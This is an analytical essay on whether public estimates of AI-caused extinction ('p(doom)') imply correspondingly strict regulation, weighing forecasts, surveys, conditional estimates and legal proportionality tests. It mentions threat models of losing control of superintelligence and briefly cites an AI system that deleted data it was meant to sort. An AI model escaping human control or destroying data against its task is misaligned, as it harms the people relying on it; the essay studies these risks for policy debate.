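# Matching the Strictness of Regulation to Stated Estimates of Catastrophic Risk

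## Stated risk estimates and the charge of inconsistency

Some people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have publicly said that it has a substantial chance, often 10% or more, of killing everyone or causing a comparable disaster. Most of the rules they support, and nearly all the rules governments have adopted, are much milder than those for passenger aircraft or nuclear reactors. Does a stated estimate of catastrophic risk commit anyone to correspondingly strict rules? The question involves decision theory, risk regulation and the politics of AI. Researchers had shared such estimates for years under the informal name p(doom), short for "probability of doom", before a resignation at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, brought them to a mass audience in September 2026.

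Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from very large amounts of data, announced on 8 September that he was leaving. In posts on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reprinted at length, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He estimated the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to find one.

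Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four similar earlier resignations or collective statements since 2023, including Jan Leike's departure from OpenAI in 2024, which drew 6.1 million views. He attributes the difference largely to timing, since public opinion had turned against data centres a few months before. He also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that spreads because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against Hubinger's 10% estimate.

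Both men were talking about systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger wrote that he thinks the risk from present models is low. Coxon told CNN, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, that current models pose no risk of extinction. Both worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors faster than people can supervise.

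### The best-known estimates

Several estimates were already in circulation when Hubinger gave his. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, gave his most recent ones in interviews with the BBC and the *Guardian*. NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* and, in China, DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* reported them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks what AI companies say about extreme risks, has collected the statements of Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* covers the figure that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave at a conference.

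| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | Hindustan Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | a decade | NDTV Profit |
| Geoffrey Hinton | October 2026 | 10–20% | AI causes human extinction | coming decades | DoNews |
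| Elon Musk | September 2023 | "above zero" | AI kills everyone | none | Future of Life Institute |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | none | Future of Life Institute |
| Dario Amodei | September 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | TechRadar |

These estimates cover different outcomes. Hubinger and Hinton mean the death of every human being, while Amodei's phrase, on TechRadar's reading, also includes misuse and breakdowns that would threaten whole societies. Extinction is one way for things to go really badly, so it can't be more likely than the broader outcome, and someone could consistently accept Amodei's 25% while putting extinction at 2%. Amodei's 25% therefore doesn't show that he is more worried than Hubinger, who gave 10%.

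The time spans also make Hinton's figures hard to compare. A steady risk of 10% per decade compounds to 19% over twenty years and about 27% over thirty. His range of 10–20% includes the first total but not the second, so whether his two figures agree depends on how many decades he had in mind. He would probably not defend either as exact. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that in the BBC interview he called it "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1% and conceded that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has objected that Hinton's number is not based on science or research. According to DoNews, Hinton replied that he is not predicting anything and wants to convey that something extremely serious could really happen.

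Other specialists are much further apart. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate at 99.99%. For Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, it gives only the remark that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of the most pessimistic specialists offer no percentage. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that everyone will die if laboratories build superhuman AI with present methods. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in the week Coxon resigned, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Both claims depend on a condition that a government could try to prevent. Hubinger's figure is unconditional.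 It presumably includes his guess about what companies and governments will do, in which case it is not an estimate of the risk of doing nothing.

Other forecasts define their terms precisely. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's rule that a useful forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline. His example is the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. That probability is lower than Hubinger's, even though it covers a smaller disaster over a longer period, so the gap reflects a real disagreement rather than a difference in definitions.

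### Credence, expected loss and stringency

All these figures are credences. A credence is how strongly a person believes something, expressed as a probability. Someone with a 10% credence in a disaster expects it about as much as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. These credences can't be calculated from past frequencies, as the probability of a car crash might be, because there are no past superintelligences from which to count how often they turned on their makers.

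Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If a dam has a 1% chance of failing this year and its failure would drown 5,000 people, the expected loss is 50 deaths for the year. Either nobody will die or 5,000 people will, but the figure lets an official compare the dam with a road that kills 50 people every year. With a world population of about eight billion, Hubinger's 10% gives an expected loss of 800 million deaths over the decade. The 1% that Hinton calls foolish gives 80 million, and 0.1% gives 8 million. If expected loss is the right measure, lowering the estimate from 10% to 1% therefore does less to answer the charge of inconsistency than one might hope.

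Stringency is how much a rule restricts, delays or adds cost to an activity. Rules for AI can be roughly ranked by stringency, from disclosure to testing, licensing, a pause and finally a ban.

Disclosure duties let a developer proceed as long as it publishes its safety procedures and test results and reports serious incidents. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that Anthropic backed laws of this type in California, New York and Illinois. Mandatory testing adds an outside examiner. In the same essay, Amodei proposes it for models above a threshold of computing power, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and wants the government to be able to block a model that presents unacceptable risks. Under licensing, a developer may not proceed until an authority approves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged senators in 2023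 to adopt federal licensing. By 2025 he was telling lawmakers that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's record.

A pause stops the work for a time. Coxon's posts mention "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" as a costly step that may be needed to prevent a global race. A ban is the strictest measure. Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is called a ban, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), the prohibition would last until a federal regulator established safety rules, which makes it closer to a pause with no set end date.

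The rungs are uneven, and some proposals fall between them. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slowing the rate at which companies improve their models' capabilities, but added that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. His proposal is stricter than testing but less strict than a pause. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, Altman promised to adopt the part of the plan that gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

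An estimate of the probability of catastrophe does not by itself determine how strict regulation should be. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon proposed no legislation and named no project that anyone could shut down. This is a little unfair to Coxon, given the temporary ban, but a reader who accepted his whole warning would still have to work out which law to ask for.

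### The argument in four steps

Coxon wrote that a common response to warnings like his is to ask why people who truly believe them are still building the technology. Critics usually press the point with aircraft. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* invites the reader to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. Almost nobody would tolerate such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor. Hinton makes the same comparison with a car that has a 10% chance of overturning. Spelled out, the charge runs as follows:

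1. The speaker believes that catastrophe has probability p.
2. A hazard of that probability and size calls for rules of at least a certain strictness.
3. The speaker favours, or follows, weaker rules than that.
4. So the speaker does not really believe the estimate, or is acting irrationally or wrongly.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, the only step that connects the facts about a person in steps 1 and 3. The Boeing comparison makes that connection feel obvious. It is fair in one respect, because it concerns the next generation of aircraft, just as Hubinger's estimate concerns systems that nobody has built. However, a passenger who hears the announcement can walk off the plane, and nobody can opt out of a disaster that kills everyone. That makes the AI case worse, since most of the people at risk never agreed to take the risk. But Boeing can also end the danger from its own aircraft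 by not building them, while an AI company that stops leaves its rivals at work. The comparison is less helpful here because it doesn't show which rule would remove the hazard.

Amodei can hardly reject the analogy, because his June essay models AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, the American regulator of air safety. The essay also says that AI may soon look more like weaponizable nuclear material and need harsher measures. A critic will reply that an aviation regulator would not let an aircraft fly if its manufacturer put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

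The charge of inconsistency does not apply to everyone with a high estimate. Yudkowsky has written that countries which break limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres. People have objected to that proposal on many grounds, but it is not too mild for his beliefs. Coxon quit his job two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026).

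Step 3 fits particular people at particular dates. Amodei gave his 25% estimate in September 2025, when his company was supporting disclosure laws, and he has moved up the ladder twice since. Altman moved the other way, and his warnings softened between 2023 and 2025, as the Future of Life Institute notes. The rules he wanted softened over the same period, so his belief and his preferred rule at least moved together. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, criticizes companies' conduct instead of their stated preferences. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he accuses technology companies of a long history of announcing one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cites OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

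Each step can fail even if the others hold. The following sections examine them in order: what stating a risk estimate of p commits a person to, whether the size of a risk determines how strict a rule should be, how strict AI rules actually are, and what people can infer from a gap between the estimate and the rules.

The United States government has already given an answer that does not dispute anybody's probability. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America cannot pause because China will not. He told a Breitbart News event that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", in the wording of The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. This in effect denies step 2. On Bessent's view, the size of the hazard cannot settle how strict a rule should be, because a strict rule at home would not restrict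 China's work and would add a danger of its own.

Washington has still pursued some joint precautions with China. President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to alert each other to serious AI incidents, though Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent announced that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) adds that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, which leaves it near the bottom of the ladder.

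## What a stated probability means for policy

A statement such as "a 25% chance of catastrophe" doesn't specify which catastrophe, by what date or under what rules. Critics who accuse a speaker of inconsistency usually treat the speaker's belief as settled because the number was announced in public, but if they guess these details wrongly, they attack a belief the speaker doesn't hold. Some computer scientists argue that governments should ignore such numbers even when forecasters define them carefully.

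### Which disaster, and by when

An estimate of catastrophic risk can depend more on how the catastrophe is defined than on which expert gives it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a panel of AI experts surveyed in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same date, the same panel's median was 2%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The two figures differ by a factor of about thirty, and either could be reported as the chance of an AI catastrophe.

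Estimates of catastrophic risk differ between studies because the studies define catastrophe differently. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. The highest figure, in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, is 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about seventy times lower. However, the MIT study counted anything that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains.

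Even professionals conflate different definitions of catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei as putting the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched its dashboard in September 2026, it described his 25% as a chance of human extinction.

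Estimates are also hard to compare when they cover different periods. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, complains that one person may use the term for the chance that AI kills us within 5 to 10 years and another for the chance that it does so within 80 to 200. A rough remedy is to convert each figure into a yearly rate. The institute's experts gave 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, which all work out at 0.07% or 0.08% a year. Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade is at least 1% a year. His 10% is only double the experts' 5% by 2100, but his yearly rate is about fifteen times theirs, and his estimate was for the death of everyone rather than a tenth of humanity.

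Some people asked for a probability of catastrophe answer with a first impression. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* collects complaints about this from people who worry a great deal about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks few people have the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that it works socially like an astrological sign. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, refused to give an interviewer a figure because he was not confident in his answer and thought the habit of asking made such figures seem more important than they are.

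An estimate also has to allow for the forecaster's mistakes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that this allowance often accounts for most of the estimate when the risk is small and poorly understood. Suppose a forecaster calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and a 5% risk if it is. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, five hundred times the original figure. The correction can also lower an estimate. If a pessimist's argument implies a 50% risk, but the pessimist gives it a one-in-four chance of being sound and would otherwise say 2%, the corrected estimate is 14%. Two people who agree on every argument can therefore state 50% and 14% because only one of them has made the correction.

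### Forecasts that already count on future rules

A forecaster's assumptions about governments are harder to find out than the date or the definition. Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) because he thinks people should want "action-conditional doom", the risk if somebody takes a particular course of action. Most published figures, probably including Hubinger's, instead average over what the forecaster expects governments to do, and that average can badly mislead a legislator.

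Suppose one forecaster believes the risk of catastrophe this century is 20% without strong rules and 1% with them, and is 90% sure that governments will adopt them. Her overall forecast is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%. A second forecaster is sure that governments won't adopt strong rules, and thinks the risk is 3% without them and 1% with them, so his forecast is 3%. The two forecasts are almost identical, but strong rules would lower the risk by 19 percentage points on her estimates and by 2 on his. If an official took her 2.9% as proof that strong rules are unnecessary and dropped them, the risk would be 20% by her estimate.

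A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suspected that some optimistic forecasts already assume that governments will ban AI or seriously curb it. The institute's panel offers some support for this. Its median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panellists also said they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The panel's 2% estimate is therefore a poor reason not to regulate, because it partly depends on regulation being introduced.

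Forecasters can avoid the problem by stating what their estimates assume. The MIT experts made one set of estimates assuming that AI continues on its current trajectory and another assuming cost-effective precautions. The number of risks above 10% was 18 in the first set and five in the second. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 forecasters estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, under different assumptions about AI capabilities and safeguards. Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that AI evaluators with read-only access to laboratories' code and research notes forecast specific disasters on the assumption that current plans continue, and that high forecasts trigger regulation.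 Such a forecast can't be low merely because the forecaster trusts the government to step in.

The wording of the assumption matters, though. Before a public event at Harvard, the median audience member gave AI a 50% chance of causing extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the researchers' question, and they list this as one likely cause of the difference. Another they list is that people who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

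Conditional forecasts also do not measure the effect of the rule itself, which is what a legislator needs to know. Governments are most likely to impose a pause after a frightening accident, so a forecaster might reasonably estimate a higher risk if there is a pause than if there is none, even if the pause itself would reduce the risk.

A critic who cites someone's stated probability of catastrophe should first ask for that person's estimate *under the rules they favour*. Amodei's 25%, for example, could come from someone who gives strong rules a one-in-five chance of being adopted, and who puts the risk at 5% with them and 30% without. (This breakdown is only an illustration.) It would be unfair to treat 25% as the risk this person accepts, because they believe their preferred rules would cut it to 5%. They would still need to explain why a 5% chance of disaster is acceptable.

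### The case against using the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction by AI lack adequate justification, however precise their wording. A forecaster can convince a sceptic by counting similar past cases, by deducing the probability from a trusted theory, or by pointing to a good record of earlier predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these works for extinction by AI.

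Estimating a probability from past cases requires a reference class, a group of comparable cases such as accidents among similar drivers. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. They accept that every reference class is partly a matter of judgement. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unprecedented in 2015 but could still count as a failed negotiation or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor say that extinction by AI is much further from anything on record.

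Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they can use the relationship between an impact's energy and its frequency to estimate how often much larger ones occur. Researchers have no equivalent method for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Some have estimated the computing power needed for human-level AI from guesses about the human brain, but even a perfect estimate would not show whether people could control such an AI.

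That leaves the forecaster's record, which Narayanan and Kapoor examine with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a long list of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know every true probability. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many predictions each would have to make before F had a 95% chance of the better score.

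With the logarithmic score, a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. These make up 1% of the list, and F's average advantage on them is about 0.0025, or 0.000025 per prediction over the whole list. Each score has a variance of about 0.1, so the random error in an average of N scores is about √(0.1/N), and N has to exceed 100 million before that error shrinks to the size of F's advantage. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, N has to be around a trillion. So someone could overestimate small risks by a factor of ten thousand for a whole career without detectably harming their record.

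The arithmetic is sound, but the figure of a hundred million depends on the set-up. F and G predict different events, so most of the noise comes from differences in luck between their lists of events. If they predicted the same events, that luck would largely cancel, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 predictions. If every question concerned an event below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. The required number is also inversely proportional to the fourth power of G's minimum, so on Narayanan and Kapoor's own terms a forecaster who never went below 10% would be detected after about ten thousand predictions. The example is strongest against people who say 1% when the truth is one in a million, and much weaker against estimates of 10% or 25%, which are the ones at issue in the charge of inconsistency.

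Nobody has made a thousand scored predictions about events resembling extinction by AI, and someone who predicts elections very well could still exaggerate this risk. The main problem is that forecasting skill may not transfer from one subject to another, and no scoring rule can fix that.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that worries a lot about extinction. They add that scoring rules push forecasters with a wide range in mind towards its upper end, because the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens is infinite. This last point is less damaging than it sounds, because the mean is the correct figure for calculating expected loss, and it can be well above the median. Someone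 who finds 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible has a median of 1% but a mean of 3.7%.

### Tournaments and surveys since 2022

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they called the most elaborate exercise of its type to date. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, some of them specialists in the risks concerned and others superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

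The median AI expert put extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters of that group gave 1% or less. Few people changed their minds after months of argument with money at stake. In a later project, the institute asked 22 people who disagreed strongly to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would shift their views the most. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried group put an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

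In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the superforecasters deserved more trust than the experts, if either group did, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters outperform specialists. The institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores that language models went on to achieve on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, while the superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. This doesn't prove that the superforecasters also underestimate AI's dangers, but it removes much of the reason for defaulting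 to the lower risk estimate.

Newer surveys have not narrowed the range much. AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median of 10% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%. Hanania notes that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. Only about 10% of those invited replied. The sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

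Language models also forecast AI risk. The Automated AI Risk Outlook, the dashboard that Tim Harford quoted, takes the median forecast of four leading models. At its launch in September 2026, their forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models to the AI Impacts question. Nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, and more reasoning barely changed the estimates. The models agree far more than people do, but they probably learned from much the same texts, including reports of these surveys, so their agreement adds little evidence.

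| Who | When | Disaster caused by AI | Deadline | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI experts | 2022 | extinction | 2100 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | none | 10% | Portfolio |
| Expert panel | May–June 2026 | a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
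| Four language models | September 2026 | a tenth of humanity dies | 2100 | 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment | none | 10.0% | *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* |

The expert panel's forecasts also show that part of the disagreement about the danger of AI is about how fast it will progress, which events will settle within a few years. The panel's median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts account for only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts across all its questions, while each expert's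 own uncertainty accounts for the rest.

### Acting on an uncertain number

Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor demand too much. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), he grants that extinction by AI has no precedent but says that its components have precedents. People would have to build AI more capable than humans, fail to align it with human goals, and then die out as other species have after losing out to a more capable one. AI already beats people at chess and Go, a system meant to sort data quickly has deleted the data instead, and other species have died out at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate since humans came to dominate the planet. A forecaster can use such cases to estimate the probability of each component, then multiply the probabilities.

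Tokson's precedents rebut the claim that the past offers no guidance, but reasonable people could still draw very different estimates from them. One forecaster could multiply 80%, 40% and 30% to get nearly 10%, while another could choose 50%, 10% and 2% and get 0.1%. Multiplication also compounds errors, so if each of the three probabilities might be wrong by a factor of three, the product might be wrong by a factor of 27. The precedents help people reason about extinction by AI, but Tokson needs more than that if legislators are to use the estimate as a quantity.

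His better reply is that governments regularly act on risks nobody can calculate precisely, such as pandemics, climate change and genetic modification, and he sees no reason to treat AI differently. He thinks they should choose the policy with the least bad worst case. He also relies on a survey in which, he says, a majority of AI experts put the risk at 10% or more. That overstated the share for the AI Impacts survey's general question when he wrote, since the 2023 median was 5%. In the next round, three months later, the share was 51%.

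A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty about extinction risk also weakens the case against regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase that risk. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about which policies would raise it. They anticipated part of this objection, but set aside the reasons forecasters might underestimate the danger because they think people who want to limit others' freedom must justify doing so first. That argument puts the burden of proof on supporters of regulation, but it gives no reason to think the risk is small.

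Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, whom Narayanan and Kapoor cite, separate the probability of an event from confidence in the estimate. They divide confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information is likely to move the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that AI forecasts do badly on the first two.

Low confidence in a probability doesn't make it lower, but it can change the best response. A rocket part that fails in one launch out of twenty carries a 5% risk. So does a new chemical if half the toxicologists put the chance of disaster at zero and the other half put it at 10%. Studying the rocket part for another year would teach the engineers very little. A year's research on the chemical might show which toxicologists are right, so a temporary restriction combined with research could be better than either a permanent ban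 or nothing. Low confidence therefore favours measures that produce information and that governments can reverse. It doesn't justify leaving the chemical on sale in the meantime, since the toxicologists who say 10% may be right.

Estimates of AI risk appear to respond to some kinds of news. The researchers' median doubled between 2023 and 2024, and the four language models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2030 rose about 40% when they assumed faster progress than the models had predicted. The tournament's participants argued with one another but learned nothing new about AI, and their estimates hardly changed.

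### Measures that suit many estimates

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor advised governments to forecast nearer and more measurable things, such as AI's effects on jobs, and to adopt policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and useful even if the risk is negligible. Their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology* makes reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right and warns that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose writers have spent much of their careers disputing environmental predictions of doom, likewise urges officials to examine concrete routes to disaster. It notes that a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if it left survivors.

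In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan no longer sound like people who think AI is overrated. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though in their first tests of this, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes it risky to rely on alignment or on keeping the models out of the wrong hands. They favour a broad set of defences, and say that resilience, society's capacity to withstand damage and recover from it, is the neglected part and must become central.

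A policy that helps at every estimate of the risk may still be far too weak for the higher ones. If better incident reporting were cheap and removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worth having whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%, but at 10% it would leave a 9% chance of catastrophe. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways asked for policies that also help if the risk is high, and a measure that leaves a 9% risk barely does that.

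How much resilience helps depends on which disaster the speaker had in mind. Spare hospital capacity and power grids that restart quickly would limit the damage from many of the misuses and breakdowns that Amodei's 25% seems to include. They would help little if everyone died, the outcome Hubinger put at 10%, because no one would be left to recover.

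## What a rule can be proportionate to

The charge of inconsistency assumes that a hazard of a given probability and size calls for rules of at least a certain strictness. People who hold this view usually say that rules should be proportionate to the risk. Almost nobody disagrees, partly because "risk" can mean several quantities. A rule that is proportionate to one of them can be far out of proportion to another.

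### Four quantities and two hazards

In the earlier example of a dam above 5,000 people, the probability of harm was 1% and the expected loss was 50 deaths. A new spillway that halved the chance of failure would reduce the risk by half a percentage point, or 25 expected deaths. The balance weighs that reduction against the spillway's cost and any harm it does elsewhere. An engineer who calls the spillway proportionate could be comparing it with the probability, the expected loss, the risk reduction or the balance, but only the last two depend on what the spillway does.

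The choice matters most when rules work much better against some hazards than others. Suppose two hazards would each kill a million people. A new strain of flu has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic, and screening passengers at airports would remove a hundredth of that risk. A laboratory has a 0.1% chance of releasing a dangerous virus, and requiring it to work in sealed rooms would remove nine tenths of that risk.

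| | Flu pandemic | Laboratory release |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the rule | 10% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss without the rule | 100,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Share of the risk that the rule removes | one hundredth | nine tenths |
| Risk reduction | 0.10 percentage points | 0.09 percentage points |
| Expected deaths prevented | 1,000 | 900 |
| Probability that remains | 9.9% | 0.01% |

The pandemic is a hundred times more likely than the release, but the two rules do almost the same amount of good, so they justify about the same effort. If strictness had to be proportional to probability or expected loss, airport screening would have to be a hundred times as burdensome as the sealed rooms. Costs can even make the rule for the rarer hazard much easier to defend. If screening costs $10 billion and sealing the rooms costs $1 billion, each expected death prevented costs $10 million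 at the airports and about $1.1 million at the laboratory.

Probability still matters, because a rule's risk reduction is the probability multiplied by the share of it that the rule removes. If two rules remove the same share, their benefits rise in proportion to the probabilities. Someone who argues from a high probability to a strict rule therefore assumes that strict rules work about as well against this hazard as against others. That assumption is safe for aircraft, since grounding a plane removes all the risk of flying in it. For AI, it is one of the main points in dispute. Scott Bessent's remark that America cannot pause because China will not amounts to a claim that an American pause would remove very little of the risk, or would add to it.

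The 9.9% flu risk that remains after screening also makes the search for better measures valuable. Suppose a research programme has a one-in-ten chance of producing a vaccine that halves this risk. Its expected benefit is a reduction of about half a percentage point, five times that of the screening. Further work on the laboratory could remove at most 0.01 points, because that is all the risk left there. So a person who gives a high estimate and knows of only weak rules can consistently support those rules, but should also be unusually keen to find better ones. Critics would have a much stronger complaint if that person showed no interest in looking.

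### Suitable, necessary and balanced

European courts have a standard test of proportionality. Prussian judges developed an early form of it in the late nineteenth century to restrain the police, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court later applied it to legislation, and the courts of the European Union now use a version of it. Judges check that a measure has a legitimate aim, then ask whether it is suitable, necessary and balanced.

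A measure is suitable if it can help to achieve its aim. Airport screening barely meets this test, and measuring passengers' height would fail it however likely the pandemic was.

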